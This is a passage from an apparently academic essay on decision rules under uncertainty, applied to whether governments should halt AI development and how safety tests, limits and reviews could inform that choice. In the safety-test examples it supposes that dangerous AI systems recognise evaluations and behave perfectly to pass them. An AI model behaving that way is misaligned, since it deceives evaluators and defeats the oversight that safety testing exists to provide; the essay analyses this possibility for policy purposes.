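The choice under maxmin expected utility depends on how likely halting could be to end badly. If the evidence puts the probability that halting leads to an outcome worth −100 anywhere between 0.1% and 16%, halting is worth −16 at worst. Continuing is worth −6.5 at worst, so the rule favors continuing. It would favor halting if the upper limit were below 6.5%. Expected utility favors continuing in either case, because continuing is worth 4.5 at the best estimate and halting cannot be worth more than 0.

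The calculation takes each option's worst probability separately, whether or not both could be true together, but other rules depend on how the two risks are related. If whatever makes AI dangerous also makes halting dangerous, the two probabilities rise together from the bottom of their ranges to the top. Continuing is then better by about 9.5 throughout, and even the rules for imprecise probabilities permit only continuing. If the risks move in opposite directions, halting is better at one extreme and continuing at the other, so those rules permit both. A government would therefore need evidence about how the risks are connected as well as how large they are.

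Ambiguity aversion can even lead a government to continue when maximizing expected utility would lead it to halt. Suppose researchers have established that continuing carries exactly a 10% risk of catastrophe, which makes it worth −1. Halting carries a risk between 0% and 5%, with a best estimate of 0.5%, so it is worth −0.5 at the best estimate and −5 at worst. A government that maximizes expected utility would halt, but one that follows maxmin expected utility would continue, even though continuing is at least twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

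The cautious government continues because doing so also brings a 90% chance of gaining 10, which is worth 9 and makes up for most of the danger. An expected-utility maximiser who believed that halting carried a 5% risk would also continue. But the government believes that the risk is probably about 0.5%, and continues because it values halting as if the highest credible figure, 5%, were the true one. Alpha-maxmin would halt here only if the weight on the worst case were below 0.2, so in this example the more pessimistic chooser builds AI.

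Apart from the tie under maximin, these results are recommendations a government could act on. Maxmin expected utility produces a similar tie if the evidence rules out nothing about either option. Both probability ranges then run from 0% to 100%, so continuing and halting are each worth −100 at worst. A government in that position has to find out more or use a different rule. Anyone who asks for a halt on worst-case grounds therefore has to provide some evidence that a halt is safe, a requirement that the plain AI table doesn't show.

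### Would a halt be permanent?

Another possible worst case of halting is that development never starts again. In November 2026 two writers on the online forum LessWrong took opposite views of this danger. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from stopping AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from stopping it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again.

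Later that month, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. In wolajacy's view, only two basic forces drive AI progress, Moore's law (the long-run trend towards cheaper computing) and growing investment, and investment would be hard to revive because it depends on momentum and market sentiment. wolajacy concludes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

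Grace's comparison assumes that the man is already on fire. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, the man may or may not be on fire, so the downsides of using the water matter. On the other side, wolajacy's argument about investment supports a long delay better than a permanent end. If Moore's law continued through the slump, computing power for advanced AI would keep getting cheaper, and a smaller investment would eventually be enough.

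The bans on human cloning and on editing the human germline, the genes that people pass on to their children, are precedents for a long ban, and it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. But companies expect to earn far more from AI than anyone expected to earn from cloning, which suggests that pressure to restart AI development would be stronger.

The table gives a permanent halt a value of 0, since the whole gain of 10 is lost. A temporary halt is worth more if development resumes on safer terms. Suppose a pause removes all danger but the delay loses 1 unit of value, so that restarting is worth 9. At the best estimate of the risk, 5%, continuing now is worth 4.5. Pausing therefore has higher expected utility as long as the chance of never restarting is below 50%. If the pause only halves the risk, restarting is worth 6.25 and that chance must be below 28%. If nobody learns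 anything during the pause, the risk stays at 5% and restarting is worth 3.5, so continuing has higher expected utility even if a restart is certain.

The dispute about restarting therefore matters a good deal to an expected-utility maximiser, and so does the less noticed question of what researchers would achieve in the meantime. For maxmin expected utility, permanence alone makes no difference. Even if nobody ever restarted, halting would be worth 0, which is better than −6.5. (A government that follows a worst-case rule might also refuse to restart after favourable evidence arrives, but that is a problem about consistency over time.)

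Whether a halt is permanent would matter if AI's benefits were valued more highly. wolajacy prefers a moderate existential risk to never building superintelligence. If "moderate" means 20%, the halting threshold must be at least 20%, so with a loss of 100 the gain from success must be at least 25. Maxmin expected utility would then also recommend continuing, since it does so whenever the gain is above about 17.6. Grace's claim that very little would be lost through overregulation implies a much smaller gain. wolajacy and Grace disagree about both how long a halt would last and how much humanity would lose by it.

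### Giving up large gains

Rawls never offered maximin as a general rule for making decisions. He used it to choose principles of justice, in an imagined situation where people do not know what place in society they will have. He thought it plausible there because the situation has three features:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- She cares very little, if at all, for what she could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
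- The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes that she can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were present to the highest degree. Gardiner turned them into conditions for public policy in his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds and the extra $50 means little to you, choosing the first option would be foolhardy.

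Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. He thought they also applied to genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

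Sunstein considers four objections to this use of maximin, starting with the one he finds weakest, that the argument is trivial. If people could remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1, they would pay without needing a philosophical argument. But strong precautions are usually expensive. Sunstein thinks that following maximin on climate change would raise energy prices enough to cause serious poverty and unemployment, so it is implausible that regulators should care little about the cost. Defenders of maximin would have to drop the condition about gains to make the rule useful in hard cases.

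The next objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. The economist Richard Musgrave argued against Rawls that people may well give up some of a guaranteed minimum for the chance of larger gains, even when the stakes are great. Sunstein answers that this objection relies on probabilities, which the chooser is assumed not to have. He accepts that the objection has some force when the probabilities lie within a known band and are all small. This would apply to a government that adopted the middle half of the superforecasters' forecasts as its range. It would put the probability of catastrophe at 1% at most, but an unqualified maximin rule would still require it to halt.

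Another objection comes from Friedman's claim that people's choices always reveal probabilities. If he is right, there is no uncertainty for maximin to deal with. Besides his reply about the dogs, Sunstein asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within 50 years. He sees no frequency data we could use to tell whether the probability is 10% or 60%, and he doubts that a Bayesian has any better basis for an answer.

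Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that such complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often estimate a range of probabilities, or assign probabilities to the probabilities. For example, if a government could establish that the risk from AI was between 1% and 5%, the whole range would be below the halting threshold, and the government would have no reason to fall back on maximin. Sunstein agrees that complete uncertainty is rare but adds that such cases do arise, and that we are living with some of them.

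Sunstein concludes that regulators should ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much they would lose by avoiding that worst case. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. In one of his examples, one option has outcomes of 10 and −5, and another has outcomes of 15 and −6. Maximin would have them choose the first, but Sunstein sees little reason to follow it if −6 is hardly worse than −5 and 15 is much better than 10.

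When the numbers are already utilities and the good and bad outcomes occur in the same states, his comparison is equivalent to minimax regret over states. The first option risks missing 5, and the second risks losing 1. In the AI table, the comparison therefore favours halting however unlikely a catastrophe is. Harsanyi's objection applies to it as well, unless the government also uses Gardiner's credibility test.

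Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, had already called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably reduce well-being. He allowed exceptions. In one, the worst case is fairly likely, and in another, it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour removing the worst case in both, even without the rule. The other exceptions are cases where very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones, and cases where nobody can assign probabilities. He also warned against overlooking "miracles", uncertain outcomes that are extraordinarily good. If AI could produce a large enough miracle, his comparison would favour continuing.

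The losses from precaution also add up across hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that pays to remove each of many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It could run out of money before dealing with more ordinary dangers that have a 90% chance of happening. A government that halted ten technologies with the same payoffs as AI in the table would forgo 100 units of benefits if all ten would have gone well, which equals the loss from one catastrophe. A government using maxmin expected utility would halt only those of the ten whose probability of catastrophe could be above 9.1%.

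### Do Rawls's conditions hold for AI?

Most people can hardly accept extinction as an outcome, and forecasts of it are unreliable enough to at least partly meet the condition about probabilities. The doubtful condition is that the chooser cares little for the gains. In the running example, a gain below about 0.5 would put the halting threshold under 0.5%, so halting would have the higher expected utility at every probability in the range. If the condition held that strongly, a government would not need maximin to justify a halt, which is Sunstein's triviality objection.

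Jones's model shows why extra wealth might meet the condition that people care little about the gain, and why longer life would not. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would add little to an average American's utility, though it would add twice as much for someone who consumes half as much. A longer life would add far more. A person with a serious illness may value the hope of a cure more than everything else AI could provide, so the condition would not hold for her.

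The answer also depends on how much value a halt guarantees at least. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI while people kept using existing models. In her view, those models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Suppose they provided 6 of the 10 units that success is worth. Halting development would then be worth 6 instead of 0, so continuing could gain only 4 more, and the threshold for halting would fall from 9.1% to 3.6%. The best estimate of 5% is above that, so maximizing expected utility would mean halting.

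This brings AI closer to Rawls's condition without meeting it. How close depends on what the halt covers, because a ban on using the most capable existing models would take away some of those benefits. Existing models also could not provide the cures or the very long lives that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. Someone who greatly values these has a reason to reject maximin for AI even if she has no idea how likely a catastrophe is.

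### Is precaution incoherent?

A government could accept the drawbacks of precaution and still find that its principle contradicts itself. Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle, which ranks options by how likely they are to have a fatal outcome, conflicts with a requirement he calls covariance. Under covariance, an option gets better when a bad outcome becomes less likely and everything else stays equal. The earlier example of two development plans shows this conflict.

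Peterson's proof also uses a dominance condition and assumes that the chooser can rank all the options. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains without either assumption.

An earlier proof by Peterson (2002) concerns people who are especially averse to catastrophes, meaning all outcomes below some level of utility. Stefánsson reports that this attitude violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory, so giving up expected utility is not always enough to make the attitude consistent.

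Drawing a line between catastrophes and other losses can lead to bad decisions if avoiding catastrophe takes absolute priority. A government that set the line at −50 would accept a certain loss of 49 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 51. Stefánsson notes that expected utility also has an uncomfortable implication, because it permits risking any disaster for a high enough chance of a slight improvement on the status quo. He thinks it might be rational to use another method for catastrophes if they really differ in kind from other losses.

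The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied to Peterson in 2017 that the proofs apply to only a fraction of the cases in which people appeal to precaution. He doubted that anyone could extend them to incommensurable values, but Stewart has since done so. He also objected that Peterson's chooser needs a list of all possible outcomes, whereas people often want precaution when the outcomes are poorly defined. Stewart accepts that descriptions of the outcomes may be provisional and vague, but he doubts that precaution has any interesting use if nobody can describe the outcomes at all.

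These results concern a different rule, so they do not show that maxmin expected utility is incoherent. When the gain and loss are both 100, maxmin expected utility favors continuing, even though continuing is more likely than halting to end in catastrophe. It also satisfies covariance in the example of the two plans. The plan that is less likely to kill everyone has a higher expected utility when the probabilities are known. It also ranks higher when the probabilities are known only within a range, if it is better at every probability in that range. Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so it ranks the two plans equally and violates covariance even without Peterson's principle.

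Peterson's principle has another weakness when halting is also dangerous. If the risk of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 15% from continuing and between 0.1% and 16% from halting, the evidence may not show which option is riskier, in which case the principle gives no recommendation.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle against the charge that it rules out the precautions it recommends. A usable version of the principle has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution to take. Steel also requires that a version not rule out the precaution it justifies. If a version rules out building AI because that might cause a catastrophe, and halting might also cause one, the version fails this requirement, and its defender has to look for a version with a different standard of evidence.

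In the running example, the standard is how probable a catastrophe has to be before the principle forbids an option. Suppose the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5% for continuing and 0.5% for halting. A standard of 1% forbids continuing and allows halting, so it passes Steel's test. A standard of 0.1% forbids both, and one of 10% forbids neither. Any standard above 0.5% and up to 5% would work. But if the estimate for halting were 6%, every standard strict enough to forbid continuing would also forbid halting, and the principle could not justify a halt.

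The test also prevents a government from demanding less evidence of one danger than of the other. If it counts the 15% at the top of AI's range as a reason to halt, it must also use the top of halting's range. When that is 16%, every standard that calls for a halt also forbids it. Steel's requirement therefore does not guarantee that any version of precaution will favour halting. He also requires efficiency, so if a halt and a less costly precaution both pass, the government should prefer the less costly one.

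## Are these rules consistent over time?

A real government would decide about AI more than once and learn from safety tests and accidents in between. This creates a problem for some of the rival rules, but not for expected utility. A government that follows one of these rival rules can make a plan, receive new evidence, and then drop the plan whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### A test that leads to a halt either way

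Suppose the risk of catastrophe is known to be exactly 5%, and continuing is worth 4.5. Because the risk is unambiguous, maxmin expected utility recommends continuing, as expected utility does. Someone then offers the government a free safety test. The test gives the right verdict with probability *a*, which is the same for safe and dangerous systems, but evaluators know only that *a* is between 0.2 and 0.95. The value of *a* could be below one half if dangerous systems recognise the test and behave perfectly while safe ones make mistakes.

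The table shows how the test would sort 2,000 such systems, 100 of them dangerous, at each end of the range for *a*.

| Accuracy of the test | Systems that pass | Dangerous among them | Systems that fail | Dangerous among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,810 | 5 (0.3%) | 190 | 95 (50%) |
| 20% | 460 | 80 (17.4%) | 1,540 | 20 (1.3%) |

After a pass, the risk is between 0.3% and 17.4%, so continuing is worth −9.1 at worst. After a fail, the risk is between 1.3% and 50%, so continuing is worth −45 at worst. Under maxmin expected utility, the government halts in both cases. It can foresee this before the test, so it expects a value of 0 if it sees the result and 4.5 if it does not. It would therefore accept any loss below 4.5 to avoid a free safety test.

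Statisticians call this widening dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines a set of probabilities as dilating when the range for an event widens whatever the chooser observes. Here the government knows that 100 systems are dangerous, but how many of them pass and how many fail depends on the unknown accuracy. Once the government knows the verdict, the total no longer helps it much. If *a* could be anything from 0 to 1, either verdict would leave a range from 0% to 100%. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes such an extreme case, and finds that ignoring the observation does much better than using it when the original probability is close to 0 or 1.

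The government also violates the reasoning of Savage's businessman, since it would halt after either verdict and yet continues without one.

The example needs a very unreliable test. Maxmin expected utility recommends halting after a pass only if *a* could be below about 0.345, and after a fail only if *a* could be above about 0.655. If safe systems always passed, a pass could never raise the risk and dilation could not occur. Dilation can also occur without deception. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns of ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles divided between them in an unknown way. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 50%, so the bet is worth 1. After learning which urn the coin selected, the chooser can say only that the chance of black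 is between 0% and 100%, so under maxmin expected utility she refuses the bet.

### Why a single probability avoids the problem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative value for someone who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If she waits for the information, she can pick the best option for each possible result, instead of committing to one option and getting its average utility across all the results. She could still pick that same option whatever the result, so waiting is worth at least as much as choosing now.

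To use the test, an expected-utility maximiser would need to assign a probability to each possible accuracy, but only the average accuracy would affect her choice. At an average of 57.5%, the middle of the range, the risk would be 3.7% after a pass and 6.6% after a fail. She would continue in both cases, so the test would neither help nor harm her. At an average of 90%, she would continue after a pass and halt after a fail. That plan is worth 8.05, so seeing the result would be worth 3.55 to her.

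Good's theorem concerns the value she expects, by her own probabilities, before she sees the result. If she believes the test is 90% accurate but it is really 20% accurate, using it makes her worse off, even though she is consistent over time.

### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers conclude from problems of this kind that a rational person must have a single probability for each claim. Elga (2010) argues for this in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, with an example in which you learn nothing. Someone offers you two bets on a claim *H*, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance.

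| | *H* is true | *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever you think of *H*. Someone with a single probability for *H* never refuses both, because bet A is attractive if the probability is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%. But if your probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet is good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others. Rules such as E-admissibility then allow you to refuse either one, and so to refuse both. A government could make the same mistake if one ministry decided about AI development and another about defences, and neither considered the two decisions together.

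Elga considers several ways to repair the rules. A strict rule, such as always using the midpoint of the range, avoids refusing both bets. But he finds it strange that evidence too thin to support an exact probability should support exact betting odds. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so that you then want bet B. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain.

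Elga also considers letting you plan to accept bet B whenever you refuse bet A. He objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused bet A and is now considering bet B, and in the other she was only ever offered bet B. Her beliefs and the possible payments from here on are the same in both, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require her to accept bet B in one and let her refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to judging the two refusals as a sequence. Defenders of resolute choice disagree, because people who keep to their plans can end up better off by their own standards.

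In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga assumes too much about what a rational sequence of choices must look like, and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably over time.

A more damaging reply is that maxmin expected utility does not let a chooser who thinks ahead refuse both bets. Elga had listed it among the rules that allow this, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). The chooser knows that if she accepts bet A, she will then accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B too and get nothing, so she accepts both. But Elga adds that even with foresight, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the test example.

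Even if Elga is right, his argument does not determine which probability a government should use, because he says the same evidence may permit more than one sharp probability. The ministers whose probabilities are 5% and 12% can therefore both meet his requirement, just as they can both satisfy Savage's axioms.

### Keeping to a plan, or allowing more choices

The government in the test example could decide in advance how to respond to each verdict, and then follow that plan. The table gives each plan's lowest expected utility over the test's possible accuracies.

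| Plan | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| Continue after either verdict | 4.5 |
| Halt after either verdict | 0 |
| Continue after a pass, halt after a fail | −2.1 |
| Halt after a pass, continue after a fail | −4.3 |

Maxmin expected utility selects the plan to continue whatever the test shows, which is worth as much as having no test. The test therefore has a value of zero instead of −4.5. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that, under maxmin expected utility, free information never has a negative value if the chooser can commit in advance to plans that ignore it. If she has to act on the information, its value can be negative. A law that required the government to follow the test result would make the test's value negative here. In the worst case, the government would do worse under that law than by halting outright.

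The commitment is hard to keep if the result is a fail. The risk could then be as high as 50%, and the government would halt if it applied its own rule again. To keep the commitment, it would have to continue because of a calculation it made before it knew the result. Few ministers could defend that in public, and a government that expects to halt after a fail cannot count on the plan's value of 4.5.

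Bradley and Steele prefer to keep the set of probabilities and use a more permissive rule, such as maximality. Before the test, maximality permits only continuing, because the risk is known. After either verdict it permits both continuing and halting, so the government can carry on as planned without breaking its rule. Bradley and Steele prove that a rule of this type never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it may allow it. They think this is enough, since being required to pay for ignorance is what seems irrational. But the rule does not ensure that the government keeps to its plan, because it also permits halting after either verdict.

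### Restricting the set of probabilities

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) find that someone can follow maxmin expected utility without ever reversing a plan only if her set of probabilities is what they call rectangular and she updates every probability in it by Bayes' rule.

A probability assignment for the test example has two parts, the chance of each verdict and the risk of catastrophe given each verdict. A set is rectangular if it also contains every assignment that the chooser can make by combining parts from different members. The government's set is not rectangular. If *a* is 0.2, the chance of a fail is 77% and the risk after a pass is 17.4%. If *a* is 0.95, the risk after a fail is 50%. No single value of *a* produces all three figures, but a rectangular set has to include an assignment that does. Under that assignment, the overall risk before the test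 is

0.23 × 17.4% + 0.77 × 50% ≈ 42.5%.

At the other extreme, the overall risk is 0.4%. With this larger set, the government halts both before and after the test, so it is consistent. But it now acts as if the risk could be 42.5%, even though it had established that the risk was 5%.

Epstein and Schneider find the same drawback in an urn like Ellsberg's, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The chooser learns whether the drawn ball is green before she learns its exact colour. To make her set rectangular, she has to treat the chance of red as anywhere from 20% to 56%, although she knows it is a third. She then no longer prefers the bet with known odds, the preference these models were built to explain.

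In their view, the larger set combines the probabilities the chooser considers possible with the reasoning she needs to plan ahead, and they do not claim that it describes what she believes. They think the approach suits problems in which people naturally form beliefs one step at a time, as in much of finance, but accept that it is problematic for the urn. The AI test resembles the urn because the government knows the overall risk better than it knows what a verdict would mean.

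A set is also rectangular only for a particular order in which information arrives, so a government would need to know in advance which test results will arrive and when. If researchers invented a new kind of test halfway through, the government might need a different set.

### Regret and the options already given up

Regret depends on which options the chooser compares, and that list shrinks as time passes. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015), a student with an exam in two days plans to play today and study tomorrow. The next day she plays again, although she has learned nothing new.

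A government can put off a halt in the same way. Suppose it can halt now, halt after one more year, or never halt. This example uses new payoffs, with each year of progress worth 5. If AI is dangerous, continuing into the second year loses 8, and halting now gains 12 because researchers get more time to deal with the danger.

| Plan | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
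| Halt now | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Halt after one year | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Never halt | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret first recommends that the government halt AI after one year. Once that year has passed, halting at the start is no longer an option. Of the two remaining options, halting now has a largest regret of 5 and continuing has a largest regret of 3, so the government continues. If it still measured regret against the payoff of 12 it could have had by halting at the start, the largest regrets would be 7 for halting now and 10 for continuing, and it would halt as planned.

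Halpern and Leung prove that a chooser using minimax regret never reverses her plan if she keeps forgone options in the comparison and learns nothing new. Many theorists would say that an option should not matter once nobody can choose it. Under minimax regret, a decision can already depend on available options that the chooser does not want, and here the rule is consistent only if the decision also depends on options that are no longer available.

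Once information arrives, keeping the forgone options is necessary for consistency but not enough. In another version of the exam story, the student learns after the first day whether the exam will be hard or easy, and whichever she learns, she drops her plan to study. Halpern and Leung give a condition on beliefs, similar to Epstein and Schneider's, that prevents such reversals.

They also question the usual way of updating a set of probabilities. Most theorists apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, which keeps every member that gave the observation any chance at all, however small. They propose instead to lower the weight of members that predicted the observation badly. In the AI test, the chance of a pass is 90.5% if *a* is 0.95 but only 23% if *a* is 0.2. If both values start with a weight of 1, the weight on 0.2 falls to about 0.25 after a pass, and the weight on 0.95 falls to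 about 0.12 after a fail. In both cases, the value of *a* that makes continuing look worst loses most of its weight.

The next table applies several rules to the test.

| Rule | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, average accuracy 57.5% | continue | continue | continue |
| Maxmin expected utility | continue | halt | halt |
| Minimax expected regret | continue | halt | halt |
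| Minimax regret over the range | continue | continue | halt |
| Weighted regret, with updated weights | continue | continue | continue |
| E-admissibility, maximality | continue | permit both | permit both |

Under weighted regret, the plan does not change here, but the student in the exam story can reverse her plan even when the weights are updated. Minimax regret over the range only narrowly favors continuing after a pass, because the midpoint of the new range is 8.8%.

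### What could end a halt?

In the running example, a government using maxmin expected utility may plan to continue but then halt after every possible result. It cannot plan to stay halted but then resume after every possible result, because halting is worth 0 in both states. If continuing were worth more than 0 at every probability after each possible result, it would also be worth more than 0 beforehand. This asymmetry may not hold if halting carries risks of its own.

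Suppose the government has halted AI because the risk is between 0.5% and 15%, and has promised a review after a safety test. Under maxmin expected utility, it can resume only if a pass brings the top of the range below 9.1%. If the lowest credible accuracy of the test is 20%, a pass raises the top to 41%, and the halt continues. A pass lowers the top to 7% if the lowest credible accuracy is 70%, and the government needs about 64% to resume. More generally, a safe system must be at least 1.76 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, even on the least favourable credible view of the test. Bewley's rule sets the same condition for resuming once halting is the status quo.

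The evaluators therefore have to agree on the test's lowest credible accuracy before they see any results. Otherwise, an opponent of resuming can dismiss a pass by suggesting that the system might have recognised the test, and a developer can dismiss a fail by calling the test unreliable. The evaluators would need evidence for the figure, for example from trials on systems that researchers had deliberately made dangerous.

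Several weaker tests can replace one good one if their errors are independent. If a safe system is at least 1.2 times as likely to pass each test as a dangerous one, four passes are enough. But a system that recognises one test may well recognise the others, and then four passes give little more evidence than one. If a dangerous system might be just as likely to pass as a safe one, no number of passes will lower the top of the range.

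The review also needs an agreed method of updating. Halpern and Leung describe a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 25% and 75%. If the chooser treats the flips as independent and updates each probability separately, her range for the next flip is the same after 100 flips as it was at the start. A government that treated the risk from each new generation of AI in this way would learn nothing from the safe record of earlier ones, so it could keep its halt in place however much evidence of safety accumulated.

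## Are there options short of a full stop that every rule accepts?

A government can also cap how far AI development goes, slow it down, or prepare to halt it later. Decision rules that conflict on a full stop might all accept one of these options. Manski's fractional solution was an early example, but it relied on harm shrinking in proportion to the scale of development.

### Freedom up to a hard limit

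In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who does not know what a developer will learn about its own technology. The technology is either beneficial, in which case more development is better, or harmful, in which case more is worse. Development is irreversible. Both parties start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, but as development proceeds, the developer learns at least as much as the regulator. The developer is also more willing than the regulator to take risks, perhaps because other people would bear part of the harm or because it is racing its rivals.

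The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid development at each level. She wants the policy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff, whatever the developer learns. This worst-case rule applies only to the developer's learning, since the harm has a single probability.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should leave development untaxed up to a hard limit, set where she would stop if she controlled development herself. (The 2024 version adds a fixed entry fee, because revenue counts as a benefit there.) The developer might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't know, so no policy can guarantee more than she could achieve by choosing the level herself. The limit guarantees that much. If the developer reaches the limit, the result is the one she would have chosen. If it stops earlier, it has seen bad news, and the regulator, who is more cautious,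 would also have stopped on seeing the same news.

Suppose, for example, that the gain from a beneficial technology is 10 times the scale of development, and the loss from a harmful one is 100 times the square of the scale. At a scale of 1, these are the payoffs in the AI table. If the probability of harm is 10%, the expected payoff at scale *x* is 9*x* − 10*x*². This is highest at a scale of 0.45, where it is about 2. A developer that bears only half of any harm would choose a scale of 0.9, where society's expected payoff is 0.

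If the limit is 0.45, a developer that learns nothing scales up to it, and society's expected payoff is 2. Suppose instead that half of harmful technologies show a clear warning sign at a scale of 0.2, and the developer stops when it sees one. This cuts the loss in those cases from about 20 to 4 and raises society's expected payoff to 2.8.

The regulator leaves development below the limit untaxed so that the developer reacts to news much as the regulator would. A subsidy would encourage the developer to carry on after a warning. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this may have happened in some regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new financial products under lighter rules. They cite a legal review that found regulators had become cheerleaders for the firms they selected.

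### When a little learning makes things worse

Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that, without a limit, such learning can lead to worse results than no learning.

In the example, a developer that faces no limit and learns nothing stops at a scale of 0.9. Suppose that half of all harmful technologies would give a warning at that point. If none appears, the probability of harm falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the developer expands to 1.8. A regulator with the same information would have stayed at 0.9. Society's expected payoff falls from 0 to −4.05, because a warning comes too late to prevent much harm and the developer doubles the scale when none appears.

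If another check at 1.8 catches half of the remaining harmful cases, a developer that passes it doubles the scale again, and society's expected payoff falls to −12.2. After five such checks, the payoff is about −126. The developer interprets every check correctly, and each one makes harm less likely, but never by enough to justify the next expansion from society's point of view.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. In the exact worst case, the absence of bad news reassures the developer just enough to continue. They think the pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since each year without a disaster is some evidence of safety. A hard limit prevents it, but a constant tax on each unit of development does not, because slightly stronger reassurance can outweigh the tax.

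### Limits that move

The regulator learns too, and the best limit changes with her own estimate of the risk. If she treats each estimate as final, the limit in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.95 when her estimate falls from 10% to 5%. If her estimate rises to 15% instead, the limit falls to 0.28, and a developer that has already passed that point has to stop where it is. A regulator who expects to learn from further development would also weigh the value of that information.

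She has no reason to abandon this policy later. If the developer stops early, she can infer that she would have stopped too. If it reaches the limit and asks for more, she cannot rule out that it is only weakly optimistic. The standard here is modest, requiring only that no other policy would, at any point, do at least as well whatever the developer knows and better in some cases.

In the models discussed so far, people learn only by developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also lets them learn by waiting. The best policy then caps how much the technology can grow in each period. Growing slowly delays the benefits, but it preserves the option of halting at a low level if bad news arrives. The result also holds if waiting gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe, provided that making it safe does not get easier as the technology grows.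 A temporary halt is a speed limit of zero for some period. It can be the best policy in this model, but only when waiting is worth more than the development it delays.

### Does this fit an AI catastrophe?

The model needs a single probability of harm, which nobody can credibly provide for AI. If that probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%, the best limit in the example could be anywhere from 0.28 to almost 10. The next table instead applies the rules for probability ranges to the same payoffs, for development at any scale from 0 to 1 with no further learning.

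| Rule | Scale of development |
|---|---|
| Expected utility at 5% | 0.95 |
| Minimax regret over the range | 0.71 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.28 |
| E-admissibility, maximality | anything from 0.28 to 1 |
| Maximin | 0 |

When the only options were halting and full-scale development, maxmin expected utility selected halting. With a limited programme also available, it selects that instead, because any scale below about 0.57 is better than halting even at a probability of 15%. E-admissibility and maximality no longer permit a halt. Every rule in the table except maximin favours some development over none, and these rules differ only in how much.

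This agreement depends on harm growing faster than the benefits. Extinction is equally bad at any scale, but its probability might grow with the square of the scale. It would then be about 8% as likely at a scale of 0.28 as at full scale, and the expected utilities would be the same as if the harm itself grew that way. If the danger instead appears suddenly at some unknown level of ability, a small programme may not be safe. The regulator would then need probabilities for where the danger begins, and those are no easier to find.

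A limit also has to be set on something measurable. Koh and Sanguanmoo point to European and American rules that set thresholds for the computing power used in training. Better algorithms can produce a more capable system with the same computing power, so a threshold that was safe last year might not be safe now. A national limit also can't bind developers abroad.

The freedom below the limit is useful only if developers learn of danger in time to act on it. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, the developer's private knowledge adds nothing, and the guarantee is only as good as the regulator's estimate. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not think robustness is always, "or even often", a good guide to policy, but they make an exception for risky technologies because so much can go wrong without a limit.

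### Policies that are good enough in most scenarios

Other researchers look for policies that turn out acceptably in a wide range of possible futures. This approach, called robust satisficing, is common among the engineers and policy analysts who study decisions under deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines it through the work of Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who developed a method called Robust Decision Making around 2000.

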